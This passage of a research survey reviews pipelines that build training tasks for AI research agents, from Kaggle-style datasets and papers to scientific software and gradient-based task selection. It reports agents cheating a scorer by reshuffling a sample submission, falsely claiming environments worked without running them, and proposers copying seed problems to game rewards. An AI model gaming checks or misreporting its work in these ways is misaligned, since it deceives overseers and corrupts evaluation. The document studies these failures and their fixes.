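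A correct scoring program can still reward the wrong behaviour. Yang, Jiang and colleagues noticed that on hard tasks the rewards of their smaller, early models levelled off at a very low value. They found that the models were cheating, for example by shuffling the contents of the sample submission file, which shows the required format, and submitting the result. They then had another language model, o3-mini, inspect each program before it ran. If o3-mini found cheating, the program didn't run and the attempt lost half a point. The partial credit in Zhou and colleagues' training could encourage the same trick, because a valid submission with properly formatted reasoning earns 0.4 out of 1 even if its predictions are random.

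Training tasks have to differ from test tasks, or a gain might only show that the model remembers the test tasks. Yang, Jiang and colleagues removed competitions that appear in MLE-bench, as did Du and colleagues. *Sage-A1.5* (2026), which reuses Du and colleagues' pipeline, excludes competitions in the full benchmark, not just those in its 22-task version. The tasks GPT-5 wrote for ML-AutoResearch have no competition names to match, so Cai and colleagues compared task descriptions instead. They found no eight-word sequence shared between their tasks and the two benchmarks they checked, MLGym and MLAgentBench. Using a model that measures similarity of meaning, they found six training tasks that somewhat resembled a test task, and these supplied less than 0.9% of the training examples. Zhou and colleagues separated training and test tasks the least, since they based their invented tasks on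 other competitions in the benchmark they tested on.

### What survives

These pipelines restrict which tasks reach the gate. A topic needs a public dataset, a single number that measures success, and experiments short enough to repeat many times. As a result, 87% of the tasks in OpenMLE-Gym involve predicting a category or a quantity. ML-AutoResearch's instructions let GPT-5 adjust the topic to the available data, which favors questions that are easy to study (the streetlight effect). Its training filter narrows the selection further by limiting the student to tasks on which GPT-5 had already succeeded, in attempts short enough to fit the length limit.

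*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) compares 37 tasks written by experts with 47 that a pipeline generated from condensed-matter physics papers and data and an expert then reviewed. Across nine agent configurations, the average score was 1.88 on the expert tasks and 3.07 on the automatic ones. The researchers suspect that the automatic tasks covered less ground and required fewer chains of expert judgment. Even so, both sets ranked the tested Claude models in the same order. Because two sets of tasks can rank models alike while giving practice in different skills, MLE-Smith's strong correlation with human-designed tasks doesn't establish that its tasks give the same practice.

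Kaggle competitions are partly an exception, because someone cared enough about a prediction to organize a competition around it. Du and colleagues also require at least 50 teams, which is a rough sign that other people found the problem worth their time. So these tasks are more likely to be important than ones a model made up to fit a dataset. But the agent receives a problem and metric that people have already chosen, and its reward doesn't depend on whether they chose well.

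An agent trained on the surviving tasks gets a lot of practice at raising a given score, but none at choosing what to measure, noticing that a dataset can't answer the question, or dropping a question that has stopped being interesting. Yang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their own system is better at improving solutions than at judging which ideas to pursue, because a finished program's score is little evidence of whether a line of research is promising or deserves more computation.

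## Building research environments from papers and code

A published paper already contains much of what a practice task needs, including a question, a method and measurements of how well the method worked. Pipelines that start from datasets have a model find an objective to fit the data, whereas a paper starts from a problem that some researchers thought worth studying. To turn the paper into a task an agent can practise on, someone has to get the experiment running, remove the solution and write a scoring program that gives better methods higher scores. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, describe Scientist World, a pipeline in which agents do all of this without human help, and they released its first 1,000 environments.

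### Getting research code to run

Research code depends on particular versions of other software, and authors rarely list them all. In *ResearchEnvBench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 44 research code repositories, each on a machine with two GPUs and their drivers but no machine-learning libraries. The agents could install anything but couldn't change the repositories' files. Hidden checks then tested the result.

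The four agents ran on models from late 2025. Depending on the agent, the installed software could detect the GPU in 80 to 93% of repositories, but the project's own program ran on one GPU in only 42 to 49%. Among projects that support several GPUs, the program ran on several in 34 to 38%. Many failures came from components that must be compiled for one exact combination of library and driver. In one repository, a computer-vision library loaded without error but lacked its compiled part. Two agents each spent more than ten minutes and installed over 11 gigabytes of software without fixing it.

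The agents also misreported their results. Three of them each made 14 to 20 claims that something worked when it failed the hidden check, often because they relied on a clean installation log and never ran the program. The fourth made only four such claims, partly because it left uncertain entries blank. A pipeline that accepts agents' claims that their environments work without checking them would collect many broken ones.

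Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) found in *EnvAgent* that repeated attempts help language models build working environments from code repositories. They tested four older and cheaper models on 54 repositories, 21 of them research projects. With the standard coding tools Codex and Claude Code, the models produced an average of 23.5 environments that built and ran. With EnvAgent, the same models averaged 43.5. EnvAgent runs a loop in which one agent writes an installation recipe, a program builds it, and another agent reads the errors and recommends changes for the next attempt. The standard tools typically stopped within a minute and a half, while EnvAgent ran for 12 to 43 minutes on average. With the most expensive model, the cost per repository rose from $0.58 to $10.50.

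### Four builder roles

Scientist World also relies on repeated attempts. Agents in four roles take turns on one shared folder:

1. The reproducer implements the paper's method, from the authors' code if they released it and from scratch otherwise. It runs larger and larger experiments until the paper's main result appears.
2. The designer writes the problem statement, sets the metrics and rules, and divides the evaluation into a visible and a hidden part.
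3. The packager replaces files stored on the building machine with download commands, so that the environment works elsewhere.
4. The verifier audits the finished environment, and it must be an agent that took no part in building it.

Each paper goes through nine rounds: three of reproduction, three of design, one of packaging and two of verification. The pipeline switches between models from several companies so that one model's blind spots don't affect every round. At the end of a round, the agent claims a milestone. The most important milestone requires running the paper's own method, perhaps at a smaller scale, and getting results that support the paper's central claim. The next agent checks the claimed milestone against the code and logs and lowers it if they don't support it. If the milestone is then too low for the current stage, the work goes back to an earlier round.

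Lu and colleagues describe one build in detail. Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models and many image classifiers, normally contain layers that rescale the network's internal numbers to keep training stable. *Transformers without Normalization* replaced these layers with a simple learned function. The paper's full experiments trained large image models for 300 passes over the data, which exceeded the budget, so the builders used a smaller model and only 50 image categories. They also checked that the ordinary network still had room to improve. The build took 25 agent sessions and about 19 GPU-hours.

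### Rules that keep a task fair

The builders try to reproduce a paper's effect, not its exact numbers, because an agent told to match a table could tune its code toward the published values or copy them. They may shrink the model, the dataset or the length of training, but they may not change the procedure. If the authors trained a network from scratch, the builders do too. A simple baseline must still do worse than the paper's method, because otherwise the task is too easy to separate good ideas from bad ones.

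Solvers are scored on the quantity the paper tried to improve, such as accuracy. An automatic check blocks metrics that measure closeness to the published result, because no solver could then beat the paper's own method. The rules also forbid scoring by running time, which can vary severalfold between GPUs, so a paper about speed needs a substitute such as the number of operations. If a paper claims a benefit without a particular drawback, the score has to include that drawback.

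The solver gets four files that specify the question, what should improve, what kinds of change are allowed and what must stay fixed. In the normalization task, the solver can't use extra data or a pretrained model, and its network must stay within 5% of the original size. Lu and colleagues give the example of a task about improving Mamba, another type of network. An agent could replace Mamba with a transformer and perhaps score higher, but nobody would learn how to improve Mamba. The restriction makes scores comparable, but it also determines in advance which answers count. A researcher might reasonably conclude that Mamba isn't worth improving for this purpose, and the environment can't reward that conclusion.

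The scoring program reads only a method's outputs and never runs the paper's code, so any other method can replace the paper's. In the normalization task, an earlier builder broke this rule by making the scoring program load the reproduced network. The verifier found this and rewrote the program.

Environments have 32 metrics on average, 16 of them hidden. The hidden ones may use other examples, harder inputs or a different measure of the same claim, and the designer tries to make them about as difficult as the visible ones. When the solver declares that it has finished, the system freezes the solver's method and only then copies in the hidden tests. In the normalization task, the designer put every second image of each category in the hidden set. It acknowledged in its notes that hiding whole categories would have caught more shortcuts but would have needed a larger dataset.

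A solver can work in two modes. In "improve" mode it receives the paper's method and tries to do better. In "innovate" mode it receives only the problem, so the problem statement must not reveal the method. The statement for the normalization task never names the paper's function, but it does ask whether such networks can train stably with their usual normalization "removed or replaced". Asking that question was arguably the boldest part of the original research, and solvers don't have to come up with it themselves.

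### Measuring improvement over the paper

Lu and colleagues needed one score for papers with very different metrics. Their Frontier-Normalized Improvement (FNI) is

FNI = 100 × Σ w·δ / (σ·b)

where the sum runs over a paper's metrics. For each metric, δ is the gain over the reproduced method (negative if the result is worse), σ is how widely that gain varied among a fixed group of strong models, and w is the metric's weight. The last term, b, is the typical size of the group's combined score on the paper, ignoring its sign. An FNI of zero equals the paper's method, and 100 is the typical size of the group's result.

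Suppose a paper has one metric, accuracy, and its reproduced method reaches 82%. The group's gains have a standard deviation of 2 points, and b is 1.2. A new method that reaches 85% has gained 3 points, or 1.5 standard deviations, so its FNI is 100 × 1.5 / 1.2 = 125. If the standard deviation were 0.2 points, a gain of only 0.3 points would also give an FNI of 125. The score therefore compares a solver with other models and doesn't show whether the gain is large enough to matter.

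Lu and colleagues tested sixteen models on ten of the less compute-intensive environments, with up to 30 GPU-hours per attempt. Attempts beat the reproduced method on the hidden tests 84% of the time in improve mode and 74% of the time in innovate mode. A gain on the visible tests became a loss on the hidden ones in only 8% of improve attempts and 5% of innovate attempts. The 74% is how often agents beat a scaled-down copy of the researchers' method on a small problem that the agents could experiment on directly and that the method was not designed for, though Lu and colleagues present it as how often AI surpasses the human researchers.

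### What the environments cost and how good they are

The median environment took 0.4 GPU-hours, 6 CPU-hours, 76 computing jobs and 730 agent turns. All 1,000 environments together used a modest 2,286 GPU-hours, but the agents also read 51 billion tokens, so the language models probably cost more than the experiments.

The reproduced scores fell within the accepted margin of the paper's scores in 99% of environments. Lu and colleagues call the margin small, although their automatic validator rejects a main score only if it has the wrong sign, differs by a factor of two, or is off by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reproduced method beat the paper's baselines in 82% of environments, and some of the rest had no baseline that the builders could implement. Later checks found mistakes and undid at least one round of work in 37% of builds. All 1,000 environments passed the final verification, which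 was a condition of release.

No person reviewed any of them. In RSI-Forge, human experts found weaknesses that AI judges had missed, and similar weaknesses could pass every check in Scientist World.

### Which papers become environments

The pipeline began with every paper listed in four AI categories of a large preprint archive over fourteen months. The table shows how many remained after each step.

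| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| All papers in the four categories | 124,816 |
| Rated at least 75 out of 100 for quality | 33,393 |
| Analysed in detail before the analysis budget ran out | 21,354 |
| Method papers judged feasible to reproduce | 8,987 |
| Selected | 1,000 |

A language model, MiniMax M2.7, made the judgments. For the quality rating, it read only the first 15,000 characters of each paper, usually the abstract and introduction. The detailed analysis then sorted papers by type and kept only those that propose a method and measure its results. The pipeline dropped theory, benchmarks and datasets, surveys, and papers whose main contribution is a finding, because none of them gives a solver both a method to reproduce and a measured result to improve.

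Environments built from papers and code leave out much of the work of choosing what to study. Benchmark creators decide what a field should measure, and a finding often begins when someone notices a result that nobody had asked about. Agents trained in these environments, like those trained on dataset tasks, get no practice at deciding what to measure or noticing such results.

The pipeline ranked the remaining papers by

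u = √(q/10 × (1 − r/10))

where q is the paper's quality and r the difficulty of reproducing it, both out of 10. A paper with a quality of 9 and a difficulty of 7 gets 0.52, while one with a quality of 7 and a difficulty of 3 gets 0.70. Difficulty includes the coding, the data, the computing power and the running time. Cheap experiments matter because the builders have a limited budget, and because every solver then has to run experiments of its own, 25 per attempt on average. The result is a version of the streetlight effect, in which good but expensive research loses to fairly good research that fits the budget. The final step spread the 1,000 places over 18 topics so that the largest didn't crowd out the rest.

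The analysis also scored how interesting each paper's problem was, separately from its method. The ranking formula doesn't use this score.

### Environments from scientific software

Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, started from scientific software instead of papers. They built 64 environments from 27 codebases, including simulators of plasmas, oceans and flows of gas in space. Experts in each field make the decisions that Scientist World leaves to agents, such as which outputs matter physically and how much error is acceptable. A typical check accepts a computed value c if

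|c − r| ≤ a + ρ|r|

where r is the reference value and the experts set a and ρ. With r = 200, a = 0.5 and ρ = 0.01, any value from 197.5 to 202.5 passes. If a simulation is random or chaotic, the check compares quantities that should stay the same, such as total energy or the shape of a distribution. This gives varying results a reliable verifier, which the Python gate in Absolute Zero could not do.

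Once the experts have fixed the checks, agents can produce many tasks from one environment by breaking working code or deleting a routine. Of the 2,812 tasks, 2,515 ask the solver to repair a defect, 295 to write missing code and two to make a program faster. The score for a repair counts only progress beyond the broken version. If the broken code scores 0.6 and the solver's version 0.8, the solver earns (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5. On 85 hard tasks with a one-hour limit, the best agent, using Claude Fable 5.1, fully solved 67%.

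Geng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on two of the codebases. After 30 training steps, its average reward on unseen repair tasks rose from 0.36 to 0.86 in a plasma simulator and from 0.29 to 0.57 in an ocean model. The tests had only 14 and 21 tasks, respectively, all from the same software as the training tasks, and the instructions gave the file and line of each defect.

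The training also exposed a problem that would affect any long research task. An attempt that reached its time or text limit got no reward, so training made the model less likely to repeat anything it had written in that attempt. Long attempts were often at the hardest repairs. The model learned to write less in each turn, then ran out of turns more often, and its reward fell below its starting level. Geng and colleagues fixed this by counting unfinished attempts in the group's average score but not using them to update the model.

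ScienceIDE's design includes a category for discovery tasks but has none yet. In the existing tasks, the right behaviour is known in advance, so they train an agent to work carefully in large scientific programs, a skill it will need to do its own research.

### ResearchGym's hand-made tasks

Unlike Scientist World, *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) has only five tasks, with 39 sub-tasks in total. The researchers began with 1,387 papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. GPT-5 extracted details such as memory needs and available code, filters reduced the list to 90, and the researchers chose five by hand. They removed each paper's method from its code, then put it back to confirm that they could closely reproduce the published scores. They also blocked 160 web addresses where an agent might find the answer.

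An agent running GPT-5 beat the best method supplied with the task in one of 15 attempts, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In the successful attempt, which involved explaining the predictions of time-series models, it also beat the withheld method, by 0.589 to 0.463 on the main metric. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex were similarly unreliable. After one agent's program crashed, the agent noticed that the training log had stopped changing, but assumed that the system was slow to save it and waited eight hours.

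Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested whether the agent lacked good ideas or failed to carry them out. They reran each task after giving the agent a short description of the withheld method's central idea. The agent still did not beat the supplied methods on any of the five tasks, which suggests that execution was the larger problem. However, they ran each task only once with the hint, and on one task, splitting materials-science text into units for a language model, the hint raised the main score from at most 49% of the published result to 83%.

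The agents' ideas were also narrow. In more than 20 attempts at one task, every method followed the same template, apparently because the agents settled early on an approach close to the supplied code. For the materials-science text, the original researchers had collected thousands of documents to build a new dataset, while the agents always wrote text-matching rules.

These results are not directly comparable with Scientist World's much better 74%, because Scientist World used models from 2026, chose papers that take few resources to reproduce, and shrank their experiments. Garikaparthi and colleagues did no training, because only the strongest models made real progress on their tasks.

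### Training a model to propose ideas

If an agent usually fails to carry out its ideas, its score is weak evidence of whether the ideas were good. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by having a small model, Qwen3-8B, only propose ideas and a single stronger model, GPT 5.6 Sol, implement them. The stronger model is told to follow each idea faithfully and not invent another approach. Because the implementer and the conditions stay the same, differences in the average score should come from the ideas.

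They first trained the small model to imitate 1,000 examples from the recorded attempts of other agents, each pairing a task description with the reasoning and final idea of one attempt. Then they trained it on 1,500 ideas whose results were already known. The reward was the hidden test score, and for about half of the ideas they subtracted a penalty for doing better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones. They compared each idea only with others for the same problem. This second stage required no new experiments, so it took far less compute than reinforcement learning with fresh attempts. But the known results came from agents carrying out their own ideas, so a good idea that an agent implemented badly counted as a bad one.

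Lu and colleagues then took ten papers that were not in the training examples. For each paper, the untrained model and the model after each training stage proposed one idea, and GPT 5.6 Sol implemented all thirty ideas. The table shows the FNI on the hidden tests.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After training on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 41 | 84 | 106 |
| Mean | 52 | 63 | 90 |

At the median, the trained model's ideas performed about as well as the strong models' attempts used to set the scale. This is the most direct evidence so far that training on measured results can improve research ideas, not just their execution.

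However, the test used only one idea per paper at each stage and one attempt to implement it, so luck could account for part of the rise. Imitation doubled the median but raised the mean by only 11 points, and the scores became more spread out with training. The implementer also contributed a lot. Even the untrained model's median idea beat the paper's method. None of the thirty runs had GPT 5.6 Sol use its own idea, so they don't show how much the small model's ideas added. The reward also favours ideas that current agents can carry out within the budget. A proposal to collect thousands of new documents, like the one behind the original materials-science result, would probably have scored badly.

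All thirty ideas addressed questions that human authors had chosen, so the test measured only the small model's ability to answer questions, not to choose them. The model's reward depended only on how much an idea changed the given metrics, whereas other researchers have trained judges on citation records to estimate how much a piece of work matters to its field.

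## Choosing tasks by what they teach about a target

If the help-desk solver succeeds in four of eight attempts at both the task with every letter "e" deleted and the version with only 500 labelled messages, every difficulty rule rewards the proposer equally for the two tasks.

Suppose that someone trains one copy of the solver on each task, then tests both copies on ten real sorting problems that the company cares about. In this invented example, the solver averaged 80% on those problems before training. The copy trained on the missing-letters task still averages 80%, while the other copy averages 83%. The tasks' solve rates can't show this difference.

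In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much damage this can do. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and graded half of them by coin toss. The model was marked correct on those problems half the time whatever it wrote, so it learned nothing from them. As in the noisy TV problem, a rule that selected problems with solve rates nearest 50% favored the random ones, choosing coin-toss problems 82% of the time at the start and 87% after 100 steps. The resulting model averaged 15.2% on competition tests, against 37.2% for a model trained on a random selection.

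The same rule can also select too few problems of the target type. In another experiment, the target was a number puzzle called Countdown, which made up about 12% of a mixed pool of problems. The model rarely solved Countdown puzzles, so they accounted for only 8% of the rule's choices at first and 1.5% after 50 steps.

One remedy is to specify the target with a reference set, a collection of outside problems that represent the abilities training is meant to improve. The proposer earns reward for tasks that help the solver with those problems. Methods differ in how they estimate this help.

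### Measuring the gain

The direct way to find out what proposed tasks teach is to train on them and measure the result. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, with a system called SOAR. They wanted to teach a 3-billion-parameter model mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. Training directly on such problems gives almost no signal. They used half of the problems as the reference set and kept the other half for the final test.

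In each round, the proposer writes 256 problems with answers, which SOAR divides into four groups of 64. For each group, SOAR trains four copies of the solver for ten steps and tests them on 64 reference problems. The proposer's reward is

reward = average accuracy of the trained copies − accuracy of the solver before training

Every problem in a group gets the same reward. SOAR then discards the copies, unless the average reward over three rounds exceeds one percentage point. In that case, it keeps a copy trained on the best group as the new solver, so later proposals have to help a stronger model. The proposer never sees the reference problems. When the researchers showed it example questions in early experiments, it often copied them.

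Sundaram and colleagues tested the proposers by training fresh solvers on the hard problems plus 128 extra ones. The table shows the share of held-out hard problems that these solvers answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, for two collections of competition problems.

| Extra practice problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| From a proposer with the 1 − s difficulty reward | 14.1% | 9.6% |
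| From SOAR's proposer | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Written by people, from MATH | 21.8% | 11.9% |

SOAR's problems were nearly as useful as human-written ones. The difficulty reward was less reliable. Of three proposers trained with it, one collapsed, and solvers learned little or nothing from its problems. On a measure of how many distinct kinds of question a set contains, the difficulty-trained proposers scored 10.8, while SOAR's scored between 32 and 35, about the same as an untrained proposer.

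Only about a third of SOAR's problems came with a correct answer, compared with 55% under the difficulty reward. This seems to conflict with the collapses that Pu and colleagues saw when they let bad tasks into training. At least on MATH, the solvers had little time to absorb the mistakes, because they practised on the made-up problems for only 64 steps before moving to real ones. SOAR's reward also reflects any harm done by wrong answers, because a group of problems that makes the solver worse lowers its accuracy on the reference set.

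Measuring the gain takes a lot of compute. One SOAR run took 32 data-centre GPUs for 48 to 60 hours. With its published settings, each round involves about 40,000 solver attempts, which would be infeasible for research tasks that each take a GPU for an hour. The measurement is also coarse, since one extra correct answer among 64 reference problems moves a copy's accuracy by 1.6 points. *GASP* (Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the reference problems are very hard, the reward may be mostly zeros or noise. And because 64 problems share one reward, a useless problem in a good group gets as much credit as the problem that produced the gain.

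### Comparing gradients

*CompassPlay*, from September 2026, estimates the gain without training any copies. It uses the gradient, which gives, for each of the model's weights, the rate at which the model's loss (a measure of error) would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by moving each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient.

1. Let θ be the solver's current weights and L(θ) its loss on the reference set, which is low when the solver gives high probability to the known solutions. Call the gradient of this loss r.
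2. Take a proposed task with a solution that the verifier accepts, and compute the gradient of the solver's loss on that solution. Call it g.
3. Imagine one small training step on the task. With step size η, the weights move from θ to θ − ηg.
4. For a small step, the change in the reference loss is roughly each weight's movement times its slope in r, added up over all the weights. The movement is −ηg, so the total is −η(g · r), where g · r means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

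The fall in the reference loss is therefore

L(θ) − L(θ − ηg) ≈ η(g · r)

The approximation ignores how the slopes change during the step. Its error shrinks with the square of η, so halving the step cuts the error to about a quarter.

A made-up example with a two-weight model shows how this separates the help-desk tasks. Let r = (3, 4). If practising with 500 messages has the gradient g = (4, 3), then g · r = 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and a step of size 0.01 lowers the reference loss by about 0.24. If the missing-letters task has the gradient g = (4, −3), then g · r = 12 − 12 = 0, so a step of the same size changes the solver just as much but leaves the reference loss about the same.

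The product has a weakness as a reward, which a third task with the gradient (20, 0) exposes. Its product is 60, well above 24, although it points less directly at the target. It wins because its gradient is large. A proposer could exploit this by writing tasks that produce large gradients for any reason. CompassPlay therefore divides by the lengths of both gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them:

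reward = (g · r) / (‖g‖ ‖r‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The 500-message task now gets 24/25 = 0.96 and the third task 60/100 = 0.6. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a similar reward in *INFUSER*. They give another reason for using the cosine, which is that the length of a gradient tends to vary with the length of the text.

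CompassPlay gives this reward only to tasks that the solver completes in some but not all of its attempts, so it still filters by solve rate. It recomputes both gradients as the solver learns, and a task that once aligned with the target can stop doing so. In a comparison with one run per method, the cosine scored higher than the plain product by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics over the last quarter of training, though the product had led on mathematics for much of the run.

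GradAlign uses the same cosine to select from existing problems instead of rewarding a proposer. In the coin-toss experiment, coin-toss problems made up 18% of its choices at the start and 30% after 100 steps, and the model reached an average of 44.4%. Random grades push the weights in no consistent direction, so the gradients they produce rarely align with the target's.

### What the coding experiment found

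*CompassPlay* tested the reward with a 7-billion-parameter model in Absolute Zero's Python self-play. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw, but all the practice tasks were still about code. The table gives average accuracy on three coding tests and five mathematics tests over the last quarter of training, with the standard deviation where there were three runs.

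| | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver trained alone (one run) | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

CompassPlay's average was higher than the difficulty reward's on all eight tests. On coding, the 1.5-point gap is large compared with the spread between runs. On mathematics, the gap is 2.7 points, but CompassPlay's runs varied by 2.9, so three runs aren't enough to rule out chance. One of the five mathematics tests has only 40 problems, and CompassPlay's score on it varied by 6.6 points between runs. On another, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the single run that trained only the solver scored 66.1, compared with CompassPlay's 63.3.

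Mathematics was out of domain because the solver never practised it, but the reference set consisted of mathematics problems, so the reward still steered training towards it. It is a little surprising that the firmer gain came in coding. Perhaps the cosine also favours clear, well-formed tasks whatever the target. A run with an unrelated reference set would help to settle this, but the coding experiments don't include one.

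Computing the gradients made each training step take about a third longer. A full CompassPlay run used 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward, and part of its advantage comes from the extra computation. After 69 GPU-hours each, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. After 40 GPU-hours, the difficulty reward was ahead on both.

SOAR used far more compute. The CompassPlay researchers wrote their own version because the original code wasn't public, and its 20 rounds took 109 GPU-hours. Each round needed 16 training runs and produced between two and four distinct rewards for 256 tasks. Their run ended at 42.2 on coding and 33.2 on mathematics, below the untrained model. These scores are weak evidence of SOAR's best accuracy, because the researchers ran it once, for a tenth of the rounds that Sundaram and colleagues allowed, and departed from the original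 recipe in five ways.

### When the proposer can see the target

CompassPlay's second experiment was in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. It used 3,323 target theorems from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The proposer saw the statement of a theorem the solver had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a new theorem. The reward was the cosine between the gradients of the new theorem's proof and the seed's proof, with no outside reference set this time.

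The easiest way to match a gradient is to copy the problem it came from. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near copies of their seeds, meaning that more than 80% of the words and symbols in the two statements overlapped. With the difficulty reward, the share had fallen below 1% by the 40th iteration. In a check at iteration 39 that ignored the names of theorems and variables, 77.5% of CompassPlay's eligible theorems were identical to their seeds. The solve-rate filter didn't remove these copies because a solver may still fail some attempts at a theorem it has proved before, which can make a copy look learnable.

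The researchers then multiplied the reward by a novelty factor:

reward = cosine × (1 − J)

J is the number of distinct words and symbols that appear in both statements, divided by the number that appear in either. An exact copy has a cosine of 1 but also a J of 1, so it earns nothing. In a made-up example, a renamed copy with a J of 0.9 earns about 0.1, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and a J of 0.3 earns 0.35. From iteration 60 onward, copies made up less than 0.5% of eligible theorems.

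Averaged over checkpoints from iteration 15 to 115, the solver had proved 13.6 more target theorems with the combined reward than with the difficulty reward. Compared with the same baseline, it had proved 3.1 more with the cosine alone and 7.9 fewer with novelty alone. The combined reward took 93 iterations to reach the 2,010 theorems that the difficulty reward reached in 150, which saved 40% of the GPU-hours. But each method had only one run, and the combined reward added only 21 theorems in its remaining 57 iterations, so even a small lead in theorems at that stage produces a large saving in GPU-hours.

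Bailey and colleagues had used a different method to keep their proposer on target. The proposer starts from a theorem that the solver can't yet prove and writes a simpler, related one. An exact copy would earn nothing, since the solver would fail every attempt. When the reward depended only on the solve rate, however, the proposer began writing needlessly complicated statements, and more than 80% of its theorems ended in a chain of alternatives joined by "or". The researchers added a language model, the Guide, that scores each new theorem for relevance to the target and clarity. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the solve-rate reward. With the Guide, the share of theorems ending in such chains stayed close to that of the original theorems, and after 200 rounds the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts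 at each. During a long trial run, people read the generated theorems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalize the faults they found.

Jana and colleagues base the proposer's tasks on 146 programming problems that ordinary training had failed to solve. The proposer sees one of these targets and writes an easier version, which the solver must complete in 30 to 70% of attempts. The proposer then writes a harder version of the easier problem without seeing the original, so it can't copy the original's surface features. Solvers trained this way solved 2.5% more of a set of recent programming problems within 20 attempts than solvers trained by unguided self-play. They also solved some of the 146 targets that no other method tested could solve.

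### What could stand for research

Each of these systems gets its direction from its target. A proposer trained by SOAR learns which exercises help with competition mathematics, but its reward doesn't measure whether competition mathematics is worth learning. Chen and colleagues say that their 800 reference questions, taken from a graduate-level science test, define what counts as useful. Their proposer writes questions from textbook passages, and their solver improved most in general reasoning, mathematics and physics, the areas closest to the target. The person who picks the reference set still has to judge what is important to learn.

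Yang and colleagues warn that a reference set that doesn't match the final use would steer selection toward the wrong problems. But the set can be small. With ten Countdown puzzles as the target, GradAlign reached 32.7% on new puzzles, compared with 34.0% using a hundred and 10.4% using random selection. Countdown puzzles all resemble one another, though, and ten research problems could hardly represent research as a whole.

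The target could be drawn from recent papers. A proposer could earn reward for tasks that make the solver better at a few dozen held-out environments like those Scientist World builds. The target would then inherit Scientist World's bias toward new methods over surprising findings and toward cheap experiments over expensive ones.

Training on open problems would tie practice to questions that people already care about. Sundaram and colleagues imagine a future model whose target is the Riemann hypothesis, unproved when they wrote, and whose proposer finds the sequence of lemmas leading to a proof. SOAR's current reward couldn't guide that search, because it would stay at zero until some copy of the solver proved the hypothesis. The proposer would need a series of easier targets along the way, which someone would also have to choose.

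CompassPlay needs a good solution to each reference problem but no program to score new solutions, so its reference set could in principle include an experienced researcher's written reasons for dropping a project or choosing one question over another. Such records are scarce. The solver might also learn the style of good judgment before the substance, since the loss measures only the probability the solver assigns to the researcher's words.

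The gradient comparison has a horizon of only one step, and Chen and colleagues call their own version of it myopic. A reward based only on the immediate benefit to flat-ground walking might have ruled out the detour through which POET's kneeling robot learned to stand. SOAR's horizon is ten training steps, which is still short for a skill whose benefit takes a long time to appear.

Every reference set described here consists of checkable problems, which are a natural first choice because their solutions are known to be right. But such a set can't include a question that nobody has answered. For the help desk, it could contain ten sorting problems with known categories, but not the invoice question. A task that taught an agent to notice such questions might have a gradient at right angles to those of all ten sorting problems. It would then earn zero reward, like the missing-letters task.

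## How human scientists learn to choose problems

A new doctoral student is in much the same position as the help-desk agent. The student gets no score for choosing to study invoices instead of classifiers, and may wait years to find out whether the choice was good. Some students still become good at choosing. Working scientists have written advice on how to choose problems, sociologists have studied who takes on which problems, and more recent research measures parts of the process in publication records, careers and laboratory games.

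### Feasibility and interest

Most advice is to weigh two things, which Alon (2009), in *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, calls feasibility and interest. Feasibility is roughly how long the project would take, and interest is how much it would add to verifiable knowledge. Feasibility depends on the researcher's skills and the laboratory's equipment, so, like learnability, it changes as the researcher improves.

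Alon's method is to cross out any problem that another problem beats on both counts. Suppose a help-desk researcher rates four problems out of 10, giving feasibility first:

- classifying messages with only 500 labels: 8 and 5
- classifying messages without the letter "e": 7 and 1
- finding out whether clearer invoices would help: 3 and 9
- forecasting next year's complaints: 2 and 6

The 500-label problem rules out the missing-letters one, and the invoice question rules out the forecast. The choice between the remaining two depends on the person. Alon would give a beginning student the easier problem first, because quick results build confidence, and then a more interesting one. Someone starting a laboratory might take on a very hard problem that can be divided into many smaller ones.

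Alon complains that many projects are both hard and dull, partly because scientists assume that hard means good. Absolute Zero's 1 − s reward reflects the same assumption, since it is higher for harder tasks as long as the solver sometimes completes them.

Alon treats a problem's interest as a personal judgment. He advises scientists to ask which problem they would work on if nobody else existed, and to trust ideas that keep coming back for months over those of the past few days. New members of his laboratory may not commit to a problem until they have spent three months reading, discussing and planning. He says these rules have helped him and his students, but gives no data.

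Scientists also keep choosing problems after the work has begun. In Alon's account, most projects reach a stage he calls "the cloud", when experiments stop working and the original assumptions look wrong. A better problem sometimes appears there, and the researcher has to decide whether to switch to it. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* struggled at this point.

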